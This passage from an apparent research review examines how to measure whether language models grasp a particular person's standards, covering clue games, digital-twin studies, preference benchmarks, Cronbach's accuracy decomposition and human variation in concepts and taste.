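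Morrison and colleagues suggest measuring the game score, how well one player's explanation of a clue agrees with the other's explanation of the guess, and whether people feel the clues are meant for them personally. They report no experiment. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for repeated play, because most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are, in their view, broken and cannot directly test how a model adapts to new partners. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their own single-turn test leaves out this part of the game.

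A model's scores might improve over several rounds because it had learned about its partner, or just because it had become better at the game. Researchers could distinguish these by replacing the partner halfway through, since only what the model had learned about the game would carry over to the new person.

### A clue that opponents can hear

Another way to remove the common reading is to let somebody else compete for it. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) do this in *Beneath the Surface* with ATTUNED, a game for two teams of two language models. One player, the sender, sees the target and gives a clue that everybody hears. Both teams guess, and only the closer one can score: 4 points within 2.5 of the target, 3 within 7.5 and 2 within 12.5. Beyond 12.5, the closer team gets 1 point if it is the opposing team and nothing if it is the sender's. The first team to reach 20 points wins.

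Even an accurate clue gives the sender's team no advantage unless the teammate understands it better than the opponents do. Ahuja and colleagues therefore gave each team ten short stories that the other team had not read, and suggested that the players refer to them. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 91 scales, and instructed it to favour subjective ones on which shared stories would help. These include "good for a first date" to "bad for a first date", and "tastes like childhood" to "acquired taste".

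Six models played 105 games, seven between each pair of models. Each team consisted of two copies of the same model. The last column shows how often a clue earned the sender's own team at least 2 points, a measure the researchers call MindRead.

| Model | Games won, out of 35 | MindRead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 0.34 |
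| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 0.30 |

The win rates differ far more than the MindRead scores. A team also earns points by guessing well when its opponents give the clue, so a model can win without giving a clue that only its teammate understands.

Ahuja and colleagues call a MindRead score of about a third low, and the models may have earned it without communicating anything privately. If the stories were no help and both teams read clues equally well, the sender's team would be closer half the time. If the closer guess were also within 12.5 points of the target in two-thirds of rounds, which is plausible given the errors in WavelengthEval, MindRead would be a third. The ATTUNED results all come from games with stories, so they can't be compared with a score from games without them. The teammates were also copies of one model, which should have made it easier for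 the sender to predict how its team would read the clue.

The researchers suggest that the stories may have given the teams too little to work with. But after reading the games, they thought senders usually found a connection to a story and then misjudged how their teammate would interpret it. They did not test people, so it is unclear how hard the task is.

Their other game, Visual Allusions, has a clearer comparison. It follows the rules of Dixit, in which a storyteller gives a clue to a dreamlike picture and scores only if some but not all of the other players pick it out. Between 52% and 76% of the models' clues were so obvious that everybody found the picture. When two copies of a model knew they shared a set of stories, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50% for the stronger models, so models can make some use of common ground.

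Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) add a comparison with people in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*. They had six models, with 9 to 35 billion parameters, write clues for the pictures from 350 rounds in an online archive of Dixit games. For a picture of a woman in a blue cloak, a human player had written "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*, and three of the four other players identified the picture. One of the models wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak". The models almost never drew on such cultural knowledge, even when prompted to use figurative language and think about how the others would interpret the clue. The human players had one advantage, because they could choose their picture, often with a clue already in mind.

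An allusion works when the speaker correctly judges what the listener knows. Ahuja and colleagues tested whether models could make that judgement by giving GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same stories, with and without telling them that the stories were shared. When GPT-5 was told, 93% of its clues referred to a story, compared with 20% when it wasn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to the stories often in both cases (96% and 83%), but the written reasoning of both models seldom showed any sign that they had worked out what they had in common. That reasoning may be incomplete, and GPT-5's is only a summary. The prompt had also warned both models that the stories were obscure and that other players might not know them, so GPT-5 had good reason to be cautious at the start of a game, though less once another player had understood one of its references.

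## The view that alignment is predicting a particular person

On the view that alignment is predicting a particular person, an AI partner grasps someone's standard if it can use what it knows about them to predict their judgements of new cases, whatever its own judgement would be. A colleague who thinks that personal remarks have no place in a rejection, but can tell which drafts the manager will send back, would do well on a test of prediction and badly on TUX. Such a test needs real people rather than the invented profiles in the TUX study, because only a real person's judgements can show that a prediction is wrong.

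### From a profile to a score

Researchers collect information about a person, such as an interview, survey answers or past ratings, and have a model predict other judgements by the same person that it hasn't seen, called "held-out" judgements. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero, 2026), for example, uses a language model to turn 80% of a user's film or book ratings into a written description of their taste, and keeps the other 20% for testing. In some studies, people also answer the same questions twice, and the researchers divide the model's score by the person's agreement with their earlier answers.

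Suppose the manager marks 100 drafts as either cold or acceptable. Two weeks later she marks them again and gives 80 the same verdict. An assistant that has seen some of her other work correctly predicts 72 of her first verdicts. Its raw accuracy is 72%, and its normalised accuracy is 72/80 = 0.90.

The division makes sense, since nobody should expect an assistant to predict verdicts that she would not repeat. But 80% is not quite the noise ceiling. Suppose she has a settled view of each draft, which she reports with probability q and otherwise gets wrong by a random slip. Her two verdicts agree if she reports her settled view both times or slips both times, so

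q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80,

which gives q ≈ 0.89. An assistant that knew all her settled views would match about 89 of her first verdicts, for a normalised accuracy of 1.11. It can beat her own second attempt because that attempt contains slips too. Measured against a ceiling of 89, the assistant that got 72 right scores 0.81.

The bottom of the scale is just as misleading. If she marked 60 drafts as cold, an assistant that always predicts "cold" has a normalised accuracy of 60/80 = 0.75 without reading any drafts. The assistant with 72 correct predictions gets 12 more right than this constant answer, while matching her own consistency would mean getting 20 more right.

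### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. Each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script about their life story, work, health, money and politics and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games.

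The first version of the study used GPT-4o. For the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the material about one participant at a time and told it to answer as that person. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as religion, family and confidence in institutions. The researchers had compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 that overlapped. When they gave the model a person's survey answers, they left out the ones it had to predict.

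| Information about the person | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's commonest answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A paragraph they wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.76 | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
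| Their own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how far each method moves accuracy from the level reached by giving everyone the most common answer towards the level of people's own consistency. The interviews took the model only half of the way, even though a normalised accuracy of 0.88 sounds close to perfect. They look more impressive beside demographic facts, which scored 0.77 but barely improved on giving everyone the same answer.

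The information was just as important with a newer model. With GPT-4o, interview and survey answers combined scored 12 percentage points higher than demographic facts. With Claude Opus 5.5, both scores rose by about four points, and the gap was again 12 points.

Some of the predictions have little to do with standards. The researchers estimate that participants directly answer about one question in ten in their interviews and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, one participant says she is a student, so the model infers that she probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers predicted attitudes better. A model may therefore learn more about a person's standards from their other judgements than from their life story.

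The model did much worse at predicting choices in the games, where participants decided, for instance, how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. No version of the model predicted their choices more accurately than the average choice in each game did. Within a game, predictions based on interviews correlated with actual choices at about 0.11, while people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The manager might likewise say she values warmth and then send the letter with no warmth in it.

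Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though they collected the data before it existed.

### Telling people apart

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a real person from a detailed record of their answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building such twins, with answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions on their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. The twins answered held-out questions with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers.

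In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed that evaluation and added a baseline that gave everybody the other participants' average answer. The twins reached 89.0% of people's own accuracy, and the baseline reached 92.6%. The baseline had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same questions. But it could not distinguish one participant from another, so a score of 88% does not show that the twins could tell participants apart.

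Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same pool of people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to algorithms in hiring and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy has the same formula as TUX, with the twin in place of the agent. They calculated the correlation separately for each outcome across all the participants, so it rises only if the twins of people with higher answers tend to give higher answers too.

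| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model the full record raised its accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about the person, about as much as matching by personality added to TUX. The full record's advantage over 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation more than doubled, to 0.197, which is still low. GPT-4.1 produced these results at its ordinary setting. A setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers raised the correlation to 0.232, and none of the other models Peng and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better.

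In an example from Peng and colleagues, one person rates their feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and another rates theirs at 4. Twins that have only demographic facts might answer 3 for both people, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair of twins puts the two people in the right order. An assistant needs only the order to decide whom to ask for a second opinion, but it also needs the level to decide whether a letter is too cold to send.

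People's own inconsistency explains only part of the low correlation. In the Twin-2K-500 data, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question and found a correlation of 0.612 between the same people's differences from the average about four weeks apart. As with the manager's drafts, a perfect predictor could reach a higher correlation, √0.612 or 0.78, because both of a person's answers contain noise and a perfect prediction contains none. The twins' correlation on the same questions was about 0.23.

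Park and colleagues also found much stronger correlations across people than Peng and colleagues did. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.57 when the predictions used interviews and 0.64 when they used both interviews and survey answers. The correlation between people's own answers on the first test and the retest was 0.76. These figures are estimates of the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, which tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

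A better explanation is how closely the information resembles what the model has to predict. The interview script and the General Social Survey both ask about politics and religion, whereas the 19 new studies often put people in situations that their records barely cover. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within one set of twins. Leaving aside any general tendency to answer high or low, the twins' predictions accounted for 13.4% of the variation in how people departed from the average on ten questions about which policies they support, but only 0.4% on 29 questions outside that task. It is unclear whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. Either way, an assistant that has read the manager's old letters would probably predict her verdict on a new letter better than an assistant with her complete personality profile.

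### What a short profile adds

Most assistants will never have a two-hour interview to work from. Researchers often give a model a persona instead, which is a short description of a person's age, sex, education and politics. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examines how much this helps. Ahn and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that such facts explain under 10% of the variation in people's answers for many tasks, so even an ideal model would have little to use.

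Later results are consistent with this. When Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 19 studies, predictions from an empty persona accounted for 0.10% of the variation in people's departures from the average answer, those from demographic facts for 2.19%, and those from the full record for 4.44%. Park and colleagues asked people to write paragraphs about themselves, and predictions from these paragraphs were no better than those from demographic facts.

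However, length is not the main problem. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving roughly 1,300 of the participant's words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When Peng and colleagues replaced records of about 128,000 characters with summaries a tenth as long, the twins performed about as well. An interviewer's questions may draw out details that people would not think to put in a paragraph about themselves.

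A summary can also leave out what is distinctive about a person. Otero includes a summary that a model wrote from a user's film ratings. It describes a taste for action, adventure, science fiction and drama, with complex stories and iconic characters. That description would fit a large share of filmgoers.

### New people and new questions

A held-out judgement may be a new person's answer to a question that the model has seen other people answer, or the question may be new to the model too. Park and colleagues tested the first case, which is easier, by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It predicted new people's answers with 75.2% accuracy, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 achieved without such training. A much simpler method, a set of decision trees that used survey answers and demographic facts, reached 72.6%.

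This advantage can disappear when the questions change. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. Its predictions accounted for 7.57% of the variation in people's departures from the average on those experiments, but only 0.73% on 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini without that training accounted for 1.77% on the same 40. The trained model had learned how different people answer particular questions, and little of that carried over to new questions.

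Whenever the manager writes a new kind of letter, her assistant faces the harder case, because it can't learn from thousands of other managers' judgements of that letter.

### Preferences a model has to find out

In ordinary use, an assistant learns about a person from what they say. Three recent benchmarks test whether models can discover preferences this way, from conversation or past remarks. They therefore do not test what a model understands before any exchange.

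*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses three language models as an assistant, a user with hidden preferences and a judge. The user answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. After each question, the assistant attempts the task, and the judge checks whether the result satisfies every hidden preference. The conversation ends when the result satisfies them all, or after ten questions. The tasks are answering a request for advice and summarising a text. The paper also includes a game of 20 Questions, in which the assistant has to identify an object.

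In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, then about formal or casual places, and learns of the preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question, after asking about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region and festivals. The four assistants succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. All four are now old. The scores may also overstate their ability, because an assistant has up to ten attempts and can satisfy a preference by luck, for example by listing restaurants that all happen to serve mild food.

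Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, don't let the model ask anything. Their benchmark, RealPref, supplies a history of conversations with one of 100 invented users and then a new request. Each user has ten preferences that appear in the history in one of four ways:

- a direct statement;
- an explicit mention in a conversation about something else;
- a hint, such as a rhetorical question or a metaphor;
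- experiences that the user describes over several conversations, from which the model has to work out the preference.

Models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse as the hints became less explicit and as unrelated conversations lengthened the history from about 2,000 tokens to 247,000. Each user also has three preferences that never appear, which the model has to infer from the others. For example, someone who buys cosmetics not tested on animals may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Guo and colleagues found that models had further difficulty with this kind of generalisation, which is the closest their benchmark comes to testing whether a model has grasped a standard.

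They also found a flaw in multiple-choice tests. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so a model can find the right answer by picking the odd one out. When models saw one option at a time and had to judge whether each option suited the user, they typically scored much closer to chance.

*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can infer the unstated concern behind a stated preference. In one case, a user who is uncomfortable sharing their location in real time asks how to keep their family informed. An app that automatically shares their location on arrival fits the stated preference but still builds up a log of their movements. The dataset has 3,000 such cases, 300 of which are used for testing. Qwen2.5-7B followed the preference in 23.0% of the test cases without help, in 59.7%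 when it reasoned step by step, and in 84.7% after training with the researchers' own method. Ordinary training on their data reached 83.3%, so the data account for most of the improvement. But language models generated the reasoning and critiques in those data, so Qwen2.5-7B may partly have learned what another model would infer from a remark.

None of these three tests uses a real person's judgement to decide the score. Somebody, usually a language model, has written each preference down as a sentence, and the simulated user can state it as soon as the assistant asks the right question. If the assistant asks the manager what she means by "cold", however, she may not know, or she may say "unfriendly" and be wrong. Invented users also never change their minds by accident, so these tests have no noise ceiling to estimate and can't show how a model handles an inconsistent person.

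### Predicting the type instead of the person

An assistant told only that the manager is 52 and works in personnel may predict that she likes warm letters, because it associates such people with warmth. If she likes a warm letter, the prediction is correct, but the assistant would have made the same prediction for anyone of her age and profession. It could score well this way without learning anything about her.

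Peng and colleagues have evidence that twins rely on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins given full records differed on average by 0.132 from those of twins given only demographic facts, and by 0.252 from those of the people they were imitating. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because both kinds of twin share the tendencies of one model, while people's answers contain noise that no twin could reproduce.

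Park and colleagues tested whether simulations of a person agreed more often with that person or with a prediction based on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a self-written paragraph agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Those based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points. This second margin is small, but it shows that detailed information about a person can move a model away from the stereotype.

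Scoring held-out judgements separately for each person shows whether a model is predicting that person or a stereotype. Suppose two managers are identical on paper but give opposite verdicts on 40 out of 100 drafts. A model that uses only what they have in common must predict the same verdict for both, so on those 40 drafts it gets exactly half of the verdicts right, however good its stereotype is. A model that gets 70% of them right has used information that distinguishes the two managers.

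An average over all 100 drafts could hide this, so the scoring has to focus on where people differ. Ahn and colleagues did so with the twins from the 19 studies by reassigning each person's predictions to another participant in the same study. The original predictions accounted for 4.44% of the variation, but in 10,000 such reshuffles they never accounted for more than 0.036%. The twins had therefore used information about the people they were imitating, though that information may not have been specific to each individual. Demographic facts alone accounted for 2.19%, and a reshuffle that mixes young and old or left-wing and right-wing participants removes that contribution too.

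A stricter test would swap predictions only between people of the same age, sex, education and politics. If the model's predictions were still more accurate for the people they were made for, it would have used more than those categories. It might still be relying on a narrower category, such as managers who once received a form letter themselves, but that is a much weaker objection, because colleagues also predict each other from other people they have known. The manager needs an assistant that changes its prediction when she turns out not to fit the category.

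## How much of a standard is common to everyone and how much is personal

Whether an assistant needs information about the manager depends on how many other people share her standard. If nearly everyone would find her draft cold, a model that has learned how people in general judge letters already has the standard, and its close agreement with the average person is good evidence that it does. But if half of all managers would send the draft as it is, a model could predict that split exactly and still do no better than chance at predicting her judgement.

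### Two agents with opposite faults

A single score can hide whether a model has learned what people's standards have in common or how they differ. For example, person A places two items at 0.8 and 0.3, and person B places them at 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that averages the two answers 0.7 and 0.4 for both people. Each answer is off by 0.1, so the agent scores 0.90 by the TUX formula, even though its answers don't distinguish A from B. A second agent answers 0.95 and 0.45 for A, and 0.75 and 0.65 for B. It scores only 0.85 because every answer is 0.15 too high, but its answers reproduce every difference between the two people.

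Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, worked out how to separate these faults. Psychologists at the time were measuring "empathy" by asking one person, the judge, to fill in a questionnaire as they thought another person had. Let xₚᵢ be person p's own answer to item i, and yₚᵢ the judge's prediction. A bar marks an average, so x̄ₚ is the person's average over all items, x̄ᵢ is the item's average over all people, and x̄ is the average of everything. The judge's mean squared error is then the sum of four parts:

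- elevation, (ȳ − x̄)², which is large if the predictions are too high or too low overall;
- differential elevation, the average over people of [(ȳₚ − ȳ) − (x̄ₚ − x̄)]², which is large if the judge doesn't know who tends to give higher answers than others;
- stereotype accuracy, the average over items of [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)]², which is large if the judge doesn't know which items people in general place higher;
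- differential accuracy, the average over people and items of (y′ₚᵢ − x′ₚᵢ)², where x′ₚᵢ = xₚᵢ − x̄ₚ − x̄ᵢ + x̄, and y′ₚᵢ is defined in the same way. It is large if the judge doesn't know on which items a particular person departs from the usual pattern.

Despite two of the names, all four are errors, and zero is perfect. A and B both average 0.55, and the items average 0.7 and 0.4, which gives these results:

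| Part of the error | Averaging agent | Shifted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Differential elevation | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.01 | 0 |
| TUX score | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Subtracting 0.15 from each of the shifted agent's answers would make it perfect, while no adjustment of that sort would help the averaging agent.

Cronbach thought that much of the research on empathy had measured an uninterpretable mixture of these parts. For instance, Chowdhry and Newcomb found that group leaders were better than other members at estimating how many people in the group would agree with various statements. The leaders might have understood the group's attitudes better, or they might just have used the right part of the percentage scale more often.

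Later psychologists simplified the division. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* defines normative accuracy as correctly perceiving how someone resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy as correctly perceiving how they differ from it. Researchers usually calculate both with the social accuracy model, and *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, describes the procedure. They average everyone's answers to each item to get a normative profile, then subtract it from one person's answers to get that person's distinctive profile. They then estimate how strongly each profile predicts the other set of ratings. With the judge's predictions as that other set,

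yₚᵢ = b₀ + b_N(x̄ᵢ − x̄) + b_D(xₚᵢ − x̄ᵢ) + error,

where b_N measures normative accuracy and b_D distinctive accuracy. The averaging agent has b_N = 1 and b_D = 0. The shifted agent has 1 for both, and its excess of 0.15 goes into b₀, where it does no harm to either measure.

High normative accuracy is ambiguous. In an example from *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, Paige forms an accurate impression of Tyler, perhaps because she noticed something about him or because he is like most people and she knows what they are like. The average personality is also rather flattering, so a judge who thinks well of everybody will tend to have high normative accuracy. An assistant that assumes every manager wants letters to be clear, polite and kind has the same advantage.

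### When it is better to treat people alike

An agent that tries to tell people apart can easily do worse than one that doesn't try. For a single item, Cronbach breaks differential accuracy down further:

error = σ_y² + σ_x² − 2rσ_yσ_x.

Here σ_x is how much people really differ, σ_y is how much the judge predicts they differ, and r is the correlation between the predicted and real differences. Suppose σ_x is 1 and r is 0.4, so the judge has some insight. A judge who predicts the same answer for everybody has an error of 1. One who predicts differences as large as the real ones has an error of 1.2. The error is lowest, at 0.84, when the judge shrinks σ_y to 0.4. In general, the best value of σ_y is rσ_x.

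Cronbach drew a lesson for teachers, who were trained at the time to fit their methods to each pupil. Teachers who can judge what each pupil has already learned in arithmetic should set different exercises, but if they can only guess at pupils' creative potential in art, they should probably teach everyone in the way that suits the typical pupil.

The formula also helps to explain the results for digital twins. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. With that correlation, perfectly calibrated twins would reduce the squared error by only r², or 4%, compared with predicting the average for everyone. Their answers would have to vary a fifth as much as people's do. If they varied more than two-fifths as much, predicting the average would be more accurate. An accuracy score can therefore stay almost flat,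 or even fall, as a model begins to pick up real information about individuals.

People may face a similar trade-off. The weighted-average model, a theory of personality judgement, predicts that people who try hard to be accurate will see more of what is unique about someone but less of what is typical. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* tests this prediction. An assistant told to personalize everything might make the same mistake and give an eccentric letter to a manager whose tastes are mostly ordinary.

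### How closely models match the average person

The best evidence that models have the part of a standard common to everyone comes from research on how people organise concepts. Much of this research uses representational similarity analysis, which compares the relations between answers instead of the answers themselves.

A person might rate a beach 0.8 for crowdedness, a park 0.6 and a library 0.1. The distances between these ratings are 0.2 for beach and park, 0.5 for park and library, and 0.7 for beach and library. Researchers list the distances between a model's ratings of the same places and calculate the correlation between the two lists. A model that rates all three places 0.15 too high has the same distances as the person, so the analysis does not detect the shifted agent's fault. The analysis also works when the two sides give different kinds of data, such as a person's ratings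 and the activity inside a neural network, because it only needs the distances within each set of data.

This comparison can be a stricter test than comparing answers directly. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) had people and models rate sentences, including sarcasm and Gen Z slang. The models' ratings matched people's fairly well, with GPT-4 the closest. But when the researchers compared which sentences people and models treated as alike, the correlations between models and people were substantially lower, and always below those between people.

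Another common method is the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a guitar, and picks the one least like the others. No one has to define a scale or decide what a 7 out of 10 means, so elevation has no effect. To turn the choices into a map of concepts, researchers often assume that each pair has a similarity s, and that the chance of people treating i and j as the matching pair is

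P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)],

where k is the third item. If banjo and guitar have a similarity of 3 and each has a similarity of 0.5 with the lion, the formula predicts that people will pick out the lion 86% of the time. A computer adjusts the positions of all the concepts until the predicted choices fit the real ones as well as possible.

The largest collection of this kind has 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with a map built from these choices. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 of the objects, such as whether a banjo is more like a lion or a guitar. The researchers built a map from each model's answers, then rotated, resized and moved it to fit the human one. Their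 score, R², is the share of the variation in the human map that the fitted map accounts for.

Studdiford and colleagues report scores for four models at successive stages of training, and the finished versions scored between 0.24 and 0.42. Training to follow instructions was the best predictor of a high score. Size mattered less once the researchers took other features into account, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on general benchmarks. FastText, an older program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. Much of the common structure is apparently present in how people use words, so a model doesn't need to be especially capable to pick it up. The models came closest to people on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and did worse on words with several meanings.

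An R² of 0.42 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, but a map made from a second group of people wouldn't fit perfectly either, and it's hard to know how good 0.42 is without that comparison. Other recent work is more favourable. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and others (not the Du of the shopping task) in which ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 made odd-one-out choices about the same 1,854 objects. The maps produced from these choices had recognisable dimensions, such as "animal-related", and aligned strongly with the human map. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that measures based on language models best explained people's similarity judgements across both pictures and language.

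In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a vision model trained on people's odd-one-out choices predicted new ones with 61.7% accuracy. Chance is 33.3%, and the researchers estimated the highest possible score at 66.67%, so the model achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over chance.

However, all of these comparisons measure the model against a group of people. In the lion example, the formula treats the 14% who choose differently as random slips, but they might be the same people every time, with their own consistent way of grouping things. Researchers make the same assumption when they calculate a ceiling from how often different people agree, because stable personal differences lower the ceiling just as much as carelessness does. A model can reach such a ceiling without any information about how one person differs from another.

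### How often two people share a concept

Asking people the same questions twice can distinguish a personal difference from a slip. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each one an animal or a politician. Someone given "finch" decided 36 times which of two other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like a finch. Participants answered all 36 questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time.

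Marti and colleagues sorted people into groups whose members answered alike. Their method is weighted towards few groups and adds another only if the differences are too consistent to be explained by the 12% of answers that people changed. With about 100 people per word, it found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. They call each group a different concept of the same word.

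The chance that two people share a concept depends on the sizes of these groups. If the groups contain 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of people, the chance that two people drawn at random belong to the same group is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. The coordination index is calculated the same way, but from options instead of ways of answering. The actual figures were between 14% and 70% for animals, and between 13% and 33% for politicians. So for most of the words, two people who use the same word probably don't have quite the same concept.

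Another 1,000 people judged whether lists of adjectives applied to the animals or politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and that Donald Trump is rich, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. The words they disagreed about are evaluative, as "cold" is when the manager applies it to a letter. People may understand "graceful" differently, so the disagreement isn't necessarily about seals.

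Two people in different groups can still agree on most questions, so "not sharing a concept" may be a small difference in practice. Both sets of answers came from a single session. If people remembered some of their earlier answers, 88% is too high, and the method counted some ordinary inconsistency as evidence of extra groups. But Marti and colleagues point out that they asked only a few dozen questions about each word, and more questions might reveal more differences.

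The paper also gives the average agreement between different people as 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%. These figures are hard to interpret. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The 33% figure therefore can't be a simple share of matching answers, and the difference between 88% and 50% isn't a safe measure of how much of the standard is personal.

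The participants also guessed, for every question, how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was 80% or close to zero, and guessed higher only when it was above about 80%. This may be one reason why people leave their standards unstated. The manager has little reason to explain what she means by "cold" if she assumes that most people would mean the same, and she is likely to assume this even if almost nobody does.

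Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured the same kind of variation from people's own words. They had 125 people write short definitions of nine concepts: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. A language model turned each definition into a list of numbers, so that definitions with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between persons i and j is

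δᵢⱼ = α + aᵢ + aⱼ + error,

where α is the average distance for the concept and aᵢ is how much further than average person i tends to be from everyone else. Sharedness is 1 − α. It was lowest for the broad concepts, with 0.787 for "plant" against 0.846 for "rose". Idiosyncrasy is the share of the variation in distances that the personal terms account for, and it was between 65% and 73%.

This is weaker evidence of personal concepts than it sounds, because each person defined each concept only once. Even if people had picked their definitions at random, anyone who picked a strange one would have been far from everybody else, and the formula would have counted this as idiosyncrasy. One definition isn't enough to tell whether the person would write anything like it a week later.

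In a better test from the same study, participants also chose which of two descriptions was closer to their idea of each concept, such as a wild oak or a potted orchid for "plant". A program tried to predict each choice by selecting the description closer to the person's definition.

| Basis for the prediction | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% |
| Another participant's definition | 60.6% |
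| The person's own definition | 63.0% |
| The more popular option | 71.9% |
| The person's own answer when asked again | 89.3% |

Someone else's definition did nearly as well as the person's own, and always choosing the more popular option did much better than either. The figure for the more popular option is calculated from the study's counts of who chose what, and it is slightly generous because the same people supply the majority and test it. On one question about clothing, 114 out of 115 people chose the same description. But the popular option closes only a little over half of the gap between chance and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Much of the rest is probably personal, although Durstewitz and Buehler warn that people may have remembered their first answers here too.

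The nine concepts are all ordinary things, whereas a standard for letters depends on evaluative words. Another paper, *Concept Representations in Vector Space: Toward an Interdisciplinary Study of Meaning Variation* (2026), raises but does not answer the question of whether people share "thick" ethical concepts, such as cruel or brave, more than "thin" ones, such as good or right. Thick concepts combine a description with a judgement, and the description might make their meanings more alike for different people. If so, an assistant could rely on the common meaning more safely when the manager calls a letter cold than when she calls it bad.

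### Shared and private taste

Research on beauty deals with judgements much closer to the manager's. Averaging people's ratings hides how much their tastes differ. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* split people's ratings of a set of pictures into random halves, and the average ratings in the two halves had a correlation of 0.976. The average correlation between two individuals' ratings was only about 0.40.

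Both figures can be true because averaging removes whatever people don't share. If any two people correlate at 0.40, the averages of two groups of n people correlate at

0.4n / (1 + 0.4(n − 1)),

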